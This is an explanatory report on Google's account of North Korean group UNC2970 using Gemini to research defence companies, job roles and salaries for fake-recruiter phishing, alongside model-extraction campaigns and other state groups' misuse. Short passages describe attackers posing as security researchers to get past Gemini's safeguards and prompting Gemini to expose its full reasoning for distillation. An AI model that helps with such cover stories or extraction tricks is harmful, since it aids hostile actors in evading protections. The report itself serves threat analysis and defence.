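# North Korean group UNC2970's use of Gemini to profile defence and security targets

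## Background: who UNC2970 is and how a fake job offer becomes an intrusion

On 12 February 2026, Google reported that UNC2970, a hacking group backed by the North Korean government that poses as corporate recruiters, had used Google's Gemini AI models to research people and firms it might attack. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), UNC2970 looked up major cybersecurity and defence companies and mapped technical job roles and salaries.

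Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) is the Google team that tracks hackers. UNC2970 breaks into companies by offering their employees fake jobs. It collects salary figures because a convincing offer needs a believable role and wage.

### What the label means

"UNC" is short for "uncategorized". Mandiant, a security firm that is now part of Google, gives the prefix and a number to a cluster of related hacking activity when it has not yet settled who is behind it. *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) describes how analysts try to work that out. They first link technical traces, such as internet addresses and domains, that seem to belong together. From these clusters they infer the attackers' habits, skills and aims. They then try to establish an identity, but often they can name only the government that sponsors the work or benefits from it.

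The UNC label lets Mandiant publish findings before this work is finished. Shortly after the 2020 SolarWinds compromise, in which hackers reached many organisations through one software supplier, Mandiant released details about the attackers under the name UNC2452. Many months later, it merged that cluster into APT29, a Russian group it already knew. Mandiant has also merged another cluster, UNC4034, into UNC2970 because the two shared infrastructure, tools and methods.

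A group can have an UNC number even when analysts know something about its sponsor. Collier and Ronis distinguish confidence from specificity, since a team can be nearly certain that a state ordered an operation but much less certain which of its groups carried it out. UNC2970 fits this description. Galli, Ion and colleagues (2024) report in *An Offer You Can Refuse* that Mandiant has tracked the group since 2021, but they still call its North Korean connection "suspected". Google's 2026 entry on the group drops that qualifier and calls it government-backed, but does not explain why.

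### The tie to North Korean intelligence

Press accounts often connect UNC2970 with the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), North Korea's main foreign intelligence service. The published evidence links the two through another group, TEMP.Hermit. In *Stealing the LIGHTSHOW (Part One)* (2023), Mandiant suspects "with high confidence" that UNC2970 is the same actor as TEMP.Hermit, which has been active since at least 2013. *Assessed Cyber Structure and Alignments of North Korea in 2023* (Barnhart, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) places TEMP.Hermit within the RGB.

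Both links are assessments. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* explains that Google calls a link "suspected" when it has high or moderate confidence in it, but not the full confidence that would justify treating two clusters as one. Eighteen months after the 2023 assessment, Mandiant was still tracking UNC2970 separately, and Galli and colleagues wrote only that its activities "overlap with" those of TEMP.Hermit.

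UNC2970 is probably part of the RGB, but its office within the RGB is uncertain. EuRepoC, a European research project that catalogues cyber incidents, finds that most sources place the hackers known as Lazarus Group in a unit called Lab 110. The sources disagree on whether Lab 110 grew out of the better-known Bureau 121 or is subordinate to it. Barnhart and colleagues removed bureau assignments from their newer organisational chart because North Korean operators now move so quickly between tasks.

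### Overlapping names

Reports on UNC2970 often mention several other names, some used by other security companies and some covering much more than a single group. According to *Lazarus Group*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of hackers and their methods, public reporting often uses "Lazarus Group" as an umbrella term for several North Korean operators, whose work ranges from espionage to destructive attacks and theft. "Hidden Cobra" is broader still, as the US government uses it for malicious cyber activity by the North Korean government. Diamond Sleet, formerly ZINC, is Microsoft's name for a group that carries out espionage, data theft, financial crime and the destruction of corporate networks.

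| Name | Who uses it | What it covers | Relation to UNC2970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMP.Hermit | Mandiant and Google | An espionage group that targets governments, defence, telecommunications and finance | Mandiant suspects, with high confidence, that the two are the same actor |
| Lazarus Group | Many companies and the press | Several North Korean groups; most often TEMP.Hermit's activity, according to Barnhart and colleagues | Includes UNC2970 in the broad sense of the term |
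| Diamond Sleet (formerly ZINC) | Microsoft | One North Korean group, as Microsoft defines it | Mandiant found that a UNC2970 operation overlapped with activity Microsoft had described |
| Hidden Cobra | US government | North Korean government hacking in general | Wide enough to include UNC2970, but does not single it out |

The names in such a table are not necessarily synonyms, partly because each company defines its groups from the intrusions it happens to see. A firm that investigates break-ins at energy companies and a firm that monitors email accounts will collect different evidence about the same hackers, and may group them differently. For this reason, Barnhart and colleagues think their groups are unlikely to match publicly used names exactly.

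Microsoft's table of equivalents lists Labyrinth Chollima, a name from the security company CrowdStrike, beside Diamond Sleet, Citrine Sleet, Jade Sleet and Moonstone Sleet. Microsoft deliberately keeps these four groups apart, so reading every entry as "is the same as" would wrongly merge them into one.

Barnhart and colleagues also describe code and infrastructure shared among the North Korean groups, and they believe that some operators may work in the same place or even use the same workstations. Two break-ins that use the same malware may therefore be the work of different groups with a common supplier. Malpedia, a reference library of malware and hacking groups, gives UNC2970 its own page and lists no synonyms. A finding about Lazarus Group or Diamond Sleet is evidence about UNC2970 only where an investigator has linked the specific operation to UNC2970.

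Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), published on 24 July, introduced two-word names in which the second word marks origin or type, with NEPTUNE for North Korea. TEMP.Hermit became HERMIT NEPTUNE, and UNC1069, a North Korean group that concentrates on cryptocurrency, became MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. The selection of new names that Google added on 30 July does not include UNC2970. Google started with several dozen of the most active groups it tracks and is renaming others on a rolling basis, so UNC2970 may still get a new name. Google is also keeping UNC numbers for clusters in the early stages of investigation.

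### From job offer to intrusion

In Mandiant's accounts, the group's operations follow much the same sequence even though the malware changes. They begin with reconnaissance, the research hackers do before making contact, to learn which companies hold the information they want and which employees can reach it. The hackers can find much of this on company websites, job advertisements and professional profiles. A job title is a rough guide to the documents and systems a person can open, and a set of titles from one firm begins to show who reports to whom. The hackers summarise their findings in a target profile, which helps them decide whom to approach and how. Galli and colleagues noticed that the group pitched its fake vacancies at senior staff and managers, and took this as a sign that it wanted information closed to more junior employees.

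The hackers then need a persona, a false identity they use to approach the target. Mandiant found that UNC2970 kept an array of LinkedIn accounts that imitated real people and were polished enough to pass a casual check. Public information also helps the hackers sound like professional recruiters, because it gives them the right name for a speciality and the usual qualifications for it.

Contact usually starts on LinkedIn or by email. The supposed recruiter then tries to move the conversation to WhatsApp and continues it there until the target is comfortable. This is spear phishing, deception written for a particular person or small group, but it can look quite unlike the single suspicious email that staff learn to spot in security training. Changing channels also helps the attacker because an employer can scan its own email system but generally cannot see an employee's private messages.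 A person thinking of changing jobs also has good reason not to mention the conversation at work. Kovacs, reporting in SecurityWeek on a Google study of threats to the defence industry, lists hiring processes and personal email and devices among the weak points that attackers increasingly exploit, often in ways that conventional security systems miss.

Once the target trusts the recruiter, UNC2970 sends the lure, a file that appears to be a job description or a skills test, which the target by then expects to receive. UNC2970 can base these files on real vacancies. Galli and colleagues compared one with the original advertisement and found small changes to the required experience and qualifications, probably to make the post fit the victim better. Such editing requires knowledge of the job market and the victim's career.

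When the target opens the file, or runs a program that comes with it, malicious software installs itself. This software typically includes or leads to a backdoor, which gives the hackers continuing access to the computer. They can then add more tools and look for a way into the rest of the employer's network.

Research on roles and pay therefore matters most in the early steps and in the wording of the lure, and does not help the malware work. Google has not described what UNC2970 did with the salary figures it gathered. Likely uses are judging a target's seniority and offering a raise large enough to tempt the target but not so large that it arouses suspicion.

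### Operation Dream Job

Researchers call North Korean intrusions that begin this way Operation Dream Job. MITRE ATT&CK's *Operation Dream Job* dates the original operation from September 2019 to August 2020, says Lazarus Group probably carried it out, and lists defence, aerospace and government among its targets, in countries including the United States, Israel and India. Researchers at first gave separate names, Operation North Star and Operation Interception, to activity with similar job lures and code, but by 2022 they had widened "Dream Job" to cover both.

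The Dream Job label was still in use in August 2026, when TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google* applied it to new attacks on defence and aerospace firms, again attributed to Lazarus. Mandiant says UNC2970's recruitment-themed operations have "multiple overlaps" with published research on Dream Job. These overlaps place the group within a family of similar campaigns, but they do not show that it was responsible for every intrusion given that name.

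### Fake recruiters and fake workers

North Korea also runs an IT worker scheme, in which North Koreans apply for real jobs at foreign companies under false identities, mainly to earn money for the state. Barnhart and colleagues put their number in the thousands and, citing the US Treasury, place most of them under the Munitions Industry Department of the ruling Workers' Party, a separate chain of command from the RGB. The scheme has spread beyond programming. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes applicants who use false identities, proxies that disguise their location, and "laptop farms", where a helper keeps company computers running in the country where the worker claims to live.

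A fake worker has to get through the company's hiring process, where an interviewer or an identity check may catch the deception. But a fake recruiter has no contact with the human resources department, because they target someone who already works for the company and talk to that person on private accounts.

The two schemes overlap somewhat. Most of the hired workers do ordinary IT work, but Barnhart and colleagues report that some have misused their access to help North Korean hackers break in. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google's defence-industry study treats direct approaches to employees and abuse of the hiring process as one theme. Information about roles and salaries would help a false applicant as well as a false recruiter. However, Google connects UNC2970's research to phishing personas and the search for "soft targets", which are part of the false recruiter's work.

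Another North Korean group, WaterPlum, also poses as prospective employers. In *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers*, Starks (2026) reports a September 2026 warning about the group from the United States, Japan, Germany and Australia. WaterPlum has infected more than 30,000 devices worldwide. It has stolen millions in cryptocurrency, whereas Mandiant classes UNC2970 as an espionage group.

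### Why a language model helps with public information

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is information from public sources, in this case sources such as company pages, job advertisements and professional profiles. Collecting it is generally lawful, and recruiters, journalists and sales teams do it every day. For an attacker, the difficulty has always been the labour. A search engine returns a list of pages, but somebody still has to open them, discard the outdated ones, work out that two differently worded titles describe the same job, and write up the result. For a North Korean operator, much of the reading is also in a foreign language.

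A language model with access to search can do much of that work. The user asks a question in ordinary words, and the model finds relevant pages and summarises them in whatever language the user prefers. A follow-up question can narrow the result to one department or compare it with another firm. Everything in the answer may have been public already, and some of it may be wrong, so a careful attacker would still have to check it. But the model saves hours on each profile, which makes it practical to research many people in a way that was once worthwhile only for a valuable few. Google Threat Intelligence Group is describing this effect when it writes that attackers can move from reconnaissance to active targeting faster and on a broader scale.

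The same convenience makes the activity hard to recognise. Google says UNC2970's use of Gemini "blurs the distinction between routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance". An engineer considering a new job and a hacker preparing to impersonate a recruiter might both ask a chatbot which defence companies employ people with a certain skill and what they pay.

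## What Google reported about UNC2970 in February 2026

Google's public account of how UNC2970 used Gemini is five sentences long, a little over 100 words, in a report that also covers malware, propaganda and attempts to copy AI models. The report covers the last quarter of 2025, so the activity was between six weeks and four and a half months old when Google published the report on 12 February 2026.

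Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes the report as joint work by Google's threat analysts and Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The report appeared just before the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026), a short announcement for general readers, does not name any hacking groups.

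### What Google saw and what it inferred

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC2970 has consistently focused on defence targets and posed as corporate recruiters. It said the hackers used Gemini to synthesise open-source intelligence and profile high-value targets. This profiling included company searches and mapping job roles and salaries. Google said it had disabled the assets behind the activity.

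Google could have seen some of this directly in its records, since a user who asks about a defence company, a technical speciality or a salary leaves a request on its servers. "Synthesize" presumably means that Gemini condensed material from several public sources into one answer. "Mapping" suggests something more systematic than a single question about salary, perhaps a list of jobs with the usual pay for each, but Google gives no example.

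In the same sentences, Google calls the companies "high-value targets" and says the group asked about them "to support campaign planning and reconnaissance". The records can show which companies someone asked about, but both descriptions also require a judgement about why the person asked.

Google also does not make clear whether the "targets" were people, firms or both, because all its examples concern companies or types of job. Elsewhere in the report, it writes that an Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and that a Chinese group compiled details on specific individuals, but it reports nothing similar about UNC2970. The group may have looked up individual engineers too, since Google writes only that the profiling "included" searches about companies and jobs.

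Google relies most on inference when it explains what the research was for. It writes that the group was gathering "the necessary components" for tailored phishing personas and trying to identify "potential soft targets", meaning people or organisations that would be easy to compromise first. It does not claim to have seen a finished persona, a message or an approach to anyone. Google seems to reason that because UNC2970 has posed as a recruiter for years, it is probably preparing to do so again when it looks up job titles and pay.

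This inference is sensible because Mandiant had already caught the group sending altered job advertisements. But the same searches could serve other purposes. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Nation State Backed Groups Using AI for Malicious Purposes* (2025) quotes Google as saying in January 2025 that North Korean research into jobs, along with cover letters drafted in Gemini, would probably support the IT worker scheme. A spy service may also want job titles as clues to what a company is building, even if it never contacts an employee. Google's reading fits UNC2970's history better than these alternatives, though the group could have had more than one use for the information.

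### A reconnaissance finding under a phishing heading

Google attributes to UNC2970 only work that hackers do before they send a message. It does not claim that the group used Gemini to write to its victims, though the placement of the passage could easily give that impression. The passage appears under the heading "Phishing Augmentation", in a section that opens by describing how language models can write polished, culturally fluent lures and keep up long conversations with victims to win their trust. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this "rapport-building phishing".

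Google put its passage on UNC2970 under phishing, but it would have fitted better in the preceding section, on reconnaissance and target development. That section describes how models help hackers digest public information, identify decision-makers in the defence sector and chart who reports to whom, which is close to Google's description of UNC2970's research. Google does not explain the placement. Perhaps its analysts expected the group to use the research in its next fake job offer. If so, the heading reflects that expectation and is not extra evidence that Gemini wrote a lure.

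### What Google left out

The passage lacks most of the facts a reader would need to judge how serious the episode was, though Google has published such facts about other users of Gemini. The examples in the table below come from the rest of Google Threat Intelligence Group's February report, except for the version of Gemini, which comes from the group's May 2026 report.

| Missing from the UNC2970 passage | What it would help a reader judge | Similar detail that Google gave in another case |
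|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts and prompts | Whether this was a brief trial or regular work | More than 100,000 prompts in one attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning |
| Exact dates | Whether the research came before a known wave of fake job offers | September 2025, for samples of one malware family |
| Names or countries of the companies | Which employers should warn their staff | Pakistan and Ukraine, where two other groups had targets |
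| Victims | Whether the research led to an attack | A phishing campaign against the same accounts that a group had looked up |
| Version of Gemini | What the model was able to do | The exact model that a piece of Android malware used |
| Refusals | Whether Gemini's safeguards had any effect | Gemini's refusal to build prohibited tools for a Chinese group |
| Whether Gemini wrote a lure | Whether the help went beyond research | An Iranian group's use of Gemini to devise a persona |

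Google's February 2026 report does not give the number of North Korean groups that used Gemini, so readers cannot tell whether UNC2970 was typical of them. In January 2025, Google had counted at least nine such groups, as NK News reported at the time.

Google Threat Intelligence Group does not say whether Gemini refused any of UNC2970's requests. Later in the report, after describing several groups that used Gemini for coding, it writes that "these activities triggered Gemini's safety responses". This could refer to the coding alone or to all the state-backed activity described up to that point, including UNC2970's. A "safety response" might also be something short of a refusal, such as an internal alert. By contrast, Google states explicitly that Gemini did not comply with requests for prohibited tools from UNC795, a Chinese group.

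Google also does not describe any attack by UNC2970 that followed the research, or say that it looked for one and found none. It does report what followed for two other groups. UNC6418, which Google has not tied to any country, soon targeted the accounts it had looked up, while Google saw no direct targeting as a result of one Chinese group's research. The passage is good evidence that UNC2970 used a language model for research, but it does not show whether the research helped.

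### One question, three people asking it

Before negotiating a raise, an engineer might ask Gemini what a radar engineer with ten years' experience earns at a large defence company. A genuine recruiter might ask the same question before advertising a job, and a member of UNC2970 might ask it before making a fake offer. It would be impossible to tell from the question alone which of them had asked it.

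This difficulty is behind Google's remark that UNC2970's activity blurs professional research and malicious reconnaissance. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses almost the same phrase about APT31, a Chinese group that posed as a security researcher while asking about ways into American targets. But APT31's requests mentioned attack techniques and specific targets, which a safety filter could detect, whereas a question about pay mentions neither.

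Hackers often try to get past a model's safeguards by claiming to be security researchers or contestants in a hacking competition. Steve Miller, who leads Google's work on AI threats, told The Hacker News that Gemini is getting better at recognising such tricks. That improvement does little to stop UNC2970's profiling, because questions about salaries don't require a cover story.

Google soon found the same problem among attackers more generally. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers' most common use of language models "mirrors that of standard users", who do research and troubleshoot. Some attackers had asked for detailed staff hierarchies in the finance, security and human resources departments of large companies, which a salesperson might also want.

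An investigator therefore has to look beyond the question itself to details that may help, such as who controls the account, what else that person has asked, and whether the account connects to computers already associated with the group. Google has not disclosed which evidence exposed UNC2970. The paragraph that mentions "safety responses" also mentions the hackers' "operational security failures" (mistakes in covering their tracks), but it is equally vague about which groups made them.

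### Can anyone outside Google check this?

Because the questions were so ordinary, the claim that North Korean hackers asked them depends on account data that only Google can see. Google also doesn't state how confident it is in the claim. Google Threat Intelligence Group hedges elsewhere in the report, for example when it describes some activity as "likely associated" with the Chinese group APT41. The lack of a similar hedge for UNC2970 suggests that Google's analysts were fairly sure, but this is weak evidence.

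Press coverage relies on Google's report and adds no independent confirmation. The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* quotes the passage and interviews John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group. He said that North Korea and Iran were early to use AI for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access or information, but the article has no further detail on UNC2970. California Insider's *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies* repeats the finding but wrongly calls the group "Chinese-linked".

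The claim fits what Mandiant had already published about UNC2970. How much that strengthens it depends on how Google identified the group. If analysts used technical evidence to link the accounts to the group's known infrastructure, the interest in jobs and pay is further evidence that the group was UNC2970. But if they suspected UNC2970 partly because the questions looked like a fake recruiter's, the resemblance is already part of the case for the claim and isn't new evidence.

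Google also offers registered users a free collection of technical indicators from the activity in its report. Defenders can search their own networks for these indicators but cannot use them to identify who typed a question into Gemini. Google does not specify in the report whether any of the indicators relate to UNC2970.

Google does not say why it published so little, but some reasons are easy to see. If it explained how it recognised the accounts, UNC2970 could avoid the same mistakes with new accounts. Hackers do work around account bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group found Chinese groups trying out tools that register AI accounts automatically or pool many accounts. Google can also warn the companies privately, whereas naming them in public could hurt them by showing other attackers where UNC2970 had seen something worth stealing.

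Brief reports may also be useful as they stand. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* argues that AI companies' disclosures help the whole industry defend itself, and that too many organisations disregard them. An employer can learn from Google's report without verifying its attribution. Fake recruiters may use AI to research pay and job titles, which is reason enough to tell staff that a well-informed offer may not be genuine.

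The sharpest criticism of such reports concerns one from another company, Anthropic, which said in November 2025 that Chinese hackers had used its Claude models to run cyberattacks with little human involvement. A security specialist who writes as "djnn" replied that the report "smells like bullshit", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Djnn argued that a threat report should above all help others find the attack on their own networks, normally by publishing domain names, digital fingerprints of malicious files and similar traces. Some researchers suspected the report was a marketing tactic to exaggerate what AI can do, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

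djnn's standard applies only partly to UNC2970. Someone who asks a chatbot about salaries leaves no malicious file on anyone else's network, so Google may have had nothing of that sort to publish. The suspicion about marketing deserves some weight, because Google sells security services as well as AI. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) places the company on both sides of the conflict, as the developer of Gemini and as a defender against those who misuse it. Still, the UNC2970 passage would make a poor advertisement. In it Google admits that a hostile state used its product for some fairly routine reading, and it claims no remarkable ability for either the hackers or the model.

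Anthropic also investigates misuse of its own models and publishes the results itself. Its *Threat Intelligence* says that investigators work out who was responsible "where the evidence allows". *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Those partners may be able to compare a finding with their own evidence, but the public does not see the comparison.

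Account identifiers and company names could help attackers, so withholding them is easier to justify than withholding the other missing details. A rough number of prompts, the month in which they began and a plain statement about refusals would reveal very little, and Google has published similar facts about other groups. It is reasonable to believe that somebody ran these searches, since Google holds the records and would gain little by inventing such a modest story, but readers have to take the attribution to UNC2970 on trust.

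### Google's assessment at the time

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". In the same summary, it called language models "essential tools" for government-backed hackers in technical research, targeting and phishing. Both statements can be true, because a tool can become essential just by saving time, as Gemini presumably did for UNC2970.

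Google's February 2026 report was calmer in tone than its report from the previous November. Google (2025) had announced then that adversaries no longer used AI "just for productivity gains" and were deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware in active operations. UNC2970's searches are an example of using AI for productivity.

The February assessment is now out of date for hacking in general. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a software flaw that the maker has not yet fixed or even learned of) that it believed someone had developed with AI. The developers were criminals, and Google did not think they had used Gemini. By 16 November, Google had gone much further, titling a 2026 publication *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*.

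*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes a newly discovered system that could study software updates, work out which flaws they fixed and attack computers that had not installed them, without a hacker directing each step. Hultquist said attackers were still mostly targeting known, unfixed weaknesses, but with much greater speed and scale. These advances involve finding and exploiting software flaws, whereas UNC2970's fake job offers work by persuading a person to open a file.

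## What the same report attributes to other actors

News summaries of Google's February 2026 report often mention UNC2970 alongside attempts to copy Gemini and the use of Gemini for propaganda, but Google attributes neither activity to UNC2970. The Hacker News opened its story with one long sentence that starts with UNC2970's reconnaissance and ends with hacking groups "enabling information operations, and even conducting model extraction attacks". A hurried reader could easily conclude from it that the North Korean group had done all of this.

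Security Affairs' *Google* attributes these activities to "other threat groups", which correctly excludes UNC2970 but is wrong about the copying, which Google traced to private companies and researchers. The headline of ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* correctly attributes the copying to companies, which it says are "stealing" Google's models.

### How a copy learns from another model's answers

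A company that wants a model like Gemini can build one without breaking into Google. It can use an ordinary account to send Gemini thousands of questions and save the answers. It then trains its own model on these questions and answers until the model's responses come close to Gemini's. If the questions are varied enough, the new model also starts to give Gemini-like answers to questions that nobody asked Gemini.

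Engineers call it knowledge distillation when a "student" model is made to copy a "teacher" model. The technique has legitimate uses, and Google Cloud offers it to customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls it "model extraction" or a "distillation attack" when someone uses it on Gemini without permission. This breaks Google's terms of service, and Google regards it as theft of intellectual property. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports the complaint with some irony, presumably because AI companies have trained their own models on other people's work.

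The student model imitates the teacher model's answers without access to its weights, the numbers that determine those answers. It may therefore do well on the kinds of question its makers collected and badly on others, but imitation is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

In a small demonstration from January 2026, the security company Praetorian trained a replica of a model on its answers to only 1,000 queries, going through them 20 times, according to The Hacker News. The replica reached 80.1 per cent accuracy. Security researcher Farida Shafik said that companies that rely on keeping their weights private have "a false sense of security", since every answer they give a customer can help train a replica. However, 1,000 queries may not be enough to copy Gemini, which can do a far wider range of tasks.

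### The campaign of more than 100,000 prompts

Google's main example of model extraction is a campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts. The people behind it wanted Gemini's reasoning, the intermediate steps it produces before answering a difficult question. Users normally see only a summary of these steps. The full version is more useful for training a copy, because the copy can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

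The campaign tried to make Gemini show its full reasoning in the language of the user's question. Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred from the wide variety of tasks in the questions that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning, but it claims only to have "lowered the risk" of the attack. It does not say how many answers the campaign had already collected. Those answers could have been useful even without the reasoning, since ordinary distillation works with answers alone. Google also has defences that can make a student model perform worse, but it does not say whether it used them here.

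Google has not named anyone responsible for the extraction attempts. TechBriefly's *Google Gemini targeted by massive distillation attack to clone AI logic* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told NBC News they appeared to come from around the world. In its announcement for general readers, Google (2026) called extraction "a type of corporate espionage". According to The Decoder, OpenAI made a similar complaint in a memo to the US Congress, saying that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had used disguised methods to copy American models.

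Google also writes that during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models, the most capable ones, by the state-backed hackers and propagandists it tracks. Google distinguishes attacking a model, as in model extraction, from using it against other targets. UNC2970 did the latter when it used Gemini to look up salaries as part of targeting the defence industry.

The statement covers only groups that Google tracks. Google has not identified the companies that tried to copy Gemini, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them has ties to a government. Still, Google has published nothing that connects North Korea with the attempts.

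Extraction and profiling also harm different people. Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that extraction puts companies that develop or sell AI models at risk but does not usually endanger ordinary users. UNC2970's research does Google very little harm, but may help the group deceive an engineer at a defence company. Extraction is probably also easier to notice because it takes many prompts, whereas a fake recruiter may need only a few facts about a job.

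Hultquist (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, expected extraction to spread from the leading AI laboratories to other businesses that let customers use their models. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, writes that Google's September update described some campaigns against its own models that exceeded 100 million prompts, about a thousand times the figure that made headlines in February. The campaigns covered images, audio and video as well as text, and the people behind them hid their identities using proxies, stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts.

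Some criminals still steal models by breaking in, so they don't need distillation. Mitchell describes a case in which attackers took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation, then threatened to release both unless it paid a ransom.

### Influence operations

An influence operation, which Google calls an information operation, is covert, coordinated publishing meant to sway opinion. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group named actors from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia that were producing political satire and propaganda for online platforms and physical media such as printed posters. The list did not include North Korea.

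These actors used Gemini to research topics, draft articles, adapt material for local audiences and help with code. Google had not found the resulting material in circulation.

Google's failure to find this material is only weak evidence that nobody published it. Google can see what Gemini produces, but an operator can rewrite a draft before posting it, and Google is unlikely to come across a poster on a wall. The failure is better evidence that none of the material had become prominent, since Google's analysts look for such campaigns across the open internet.

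In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group named the same four countries and again had not found the Gemini-generated material in circulation. It did find other propaganda probably made with AI. The pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload had taken a genuine news video and added a false montage, with a voice-over that closely imitated the original journalist. Google suspected AI voice cloning but did not say which company's tool had produced it.

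Google's September update was similar. Mitchell said AI had made influence operators more productive at translation, writing and building personas, but had not greatly increased what they could achieve. Google had not seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. Iranian operators had used AI to write prompts for image generators, then used the generators to create false personas.

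UNC2970 also depends on false personas. Its fake recruiters each speak privately to one employee and may need that person to open only one file, whereas a propagandist's persona needs a public audience.

### Three groups that did similar research

Other hackers in the February report are more closely comparable to UNC2970 because they also used Gemini to research people they might attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that in late 2025 it had seen "direct and indirect links" between misuse of Gemini and activity outside Gemini. It did not say which cases were direct and which were indirect, but it gave enough detail about some of them to rank them roughly by how directly they were linked.

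The clearest link between Gemini use and a later attack concerns UNC6418, which used Gemini to search for sensitive account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of these accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector, so the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Even in UNC6418's case, Google does not show how much Gemini helped. It does not say whether the model supplied working addresses or the actor already had them. It also does not give the number of accounts or say whether any of the phishing succeeded.

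TEMP.Hex, a China-based group that The Hacker News identifies as Mustang Panda, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile detailed information on specific people, including some in Pakistan, and to collect data on how separatist organisations in several countries were structured and operated. Google saw no direct targeting as a result of this research, but soon afterwards TEMP.Hex included "similar targets in Pakistan" in a campaign.

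"Similar" is vague. The research may have shaped the campaign, or TEMP.Hex may have been ordered to spy on Pakistan and done both for that reason. A later finding makes the second explanation plausible. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described UNC5673, a Chinese cluster with "notable overlaps" with TEMP.Hex, as targeting governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia. If TEMP.Hex has the same regional focus, it would probably target Pakistan with or without Gemini.

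APT42, an Iranian government-backed group also known as Charming Kitten, used Gemini for more than research. It looked for official email addresses of particular organisations and studied possible business partners to find a credible reason for making contact. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and had it devise a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond. The Record reports that the group had previously impersonated media brands and sent phishing emails to Israeli journalists, cybersecurity professionals and computer science professors.

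Google does not describe any message that APT42 sent using this persona, or any campaign that followed. But the purpose of the request is much clearer than in UNC2970's case, because APT42 had a particular person in mind and wanted help approaching them.

The table ranks the four cases by how firmly Google's February report links the use of Gemini to an attack.

| Rank | Group | What it used Gemini for | What Google reported afterwards | Link to an attack |
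|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UNC6418 (country unknown) | Searching for account credentials and email addresses | Phishing against all the same accounts | Strong, because the targets match |
| 2 | TEMP.Hex (China) | Compiling details on individuals, including people in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations | A campaign that included similar targets in Pakistan | Loose, because Google saw no direct targeting as a result of the research |
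| 3 | APT42 (Iran) | Finding email addresses and devising a persona from a target's biography | No specific attack | Preparation for an approach, with no attack described |
| 4 | UNC2970 (North Korea) | Researching companies, job roles and salaries | No specific attack | None published |

The order of TEMP.Hex and APT42 is debatable. TEMP.Hex ranks higher because Google observed a later campaign, even if the connection is loose. If the ranking were based on how directly Gemini helped with deception, APT42 would come first and TEMP.Hex would be near the bottom.

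UNC2970's research may have done harm despite the group's position at the bottom. Google could compare the accounts UNC6418 had searched for with the accounts that later received phishing messages. A salary range or a job title would be much harder to match to a victim, because thousands of people may fit it. UNC2970 also tends to approach people on LinkedIn and continue on WhatsApp, which Google does not own, so an attack that grew out of the research could have taken place where Google had little chance of seeing it.

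Six days after the report came out, Hultquist wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that hackers from North Korea and Iran had moved on to using AI to "develop social engineering itself and support complex interactions". The report supports this for Iran with the case of APT42, but its passage on UNC2970 describes only research. Hultquist probably had other evidence in mind for North Korea. The same newsletter points to a Mandiant investigation of AI-enabled social engineering by another North Korean group, UNC1069.

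### Errors in press coverage

Some news stories make the links between Gemini and attacks look firmer than Google did. The Record quotes Google's remark about similar targets in Pakistan but leaves out the first half of the sentence, in which Google says it saw no direct targeting as a result of the research. This omission makes the campaign look like the result of TEMP.Hex's work with Gemini.

ITPro writes that Iranian-backed groups such as APT42 used AI models to craft phishing emails from targets' biographies, whereas Google mentions a persona or scenario. ITPro also writes that UNC2970 used Gemini "to plan attacks", but Google's wording is vaguer and does not establish that the group had chosen anyone to attack.

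Stories that combine several Google reports can suggest a link between two facts by placing them side by side. In its article on Google's study of threats to the defence industry, The Hacker News says UNC2970 conducted Operation Dream Job against aerospace, defence and energy companies "in addition to" using AI for reconnaissance. Both statements may be correct, but they do not show that the AI research led to any of those intrusions.

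California Insider wrongly linked UNC2970 to China, and so did Prophecy Update's *Google report* (2026), which called the group "China-linked". Another site reposted California Insider's article with a credit to The Epoch Times. The mistake could mislead an employer about what to look out for, because California Insider reports that Chinese groups often enter through devices at the edge of a company's network, while UNC2970 sends its targets a job offer.

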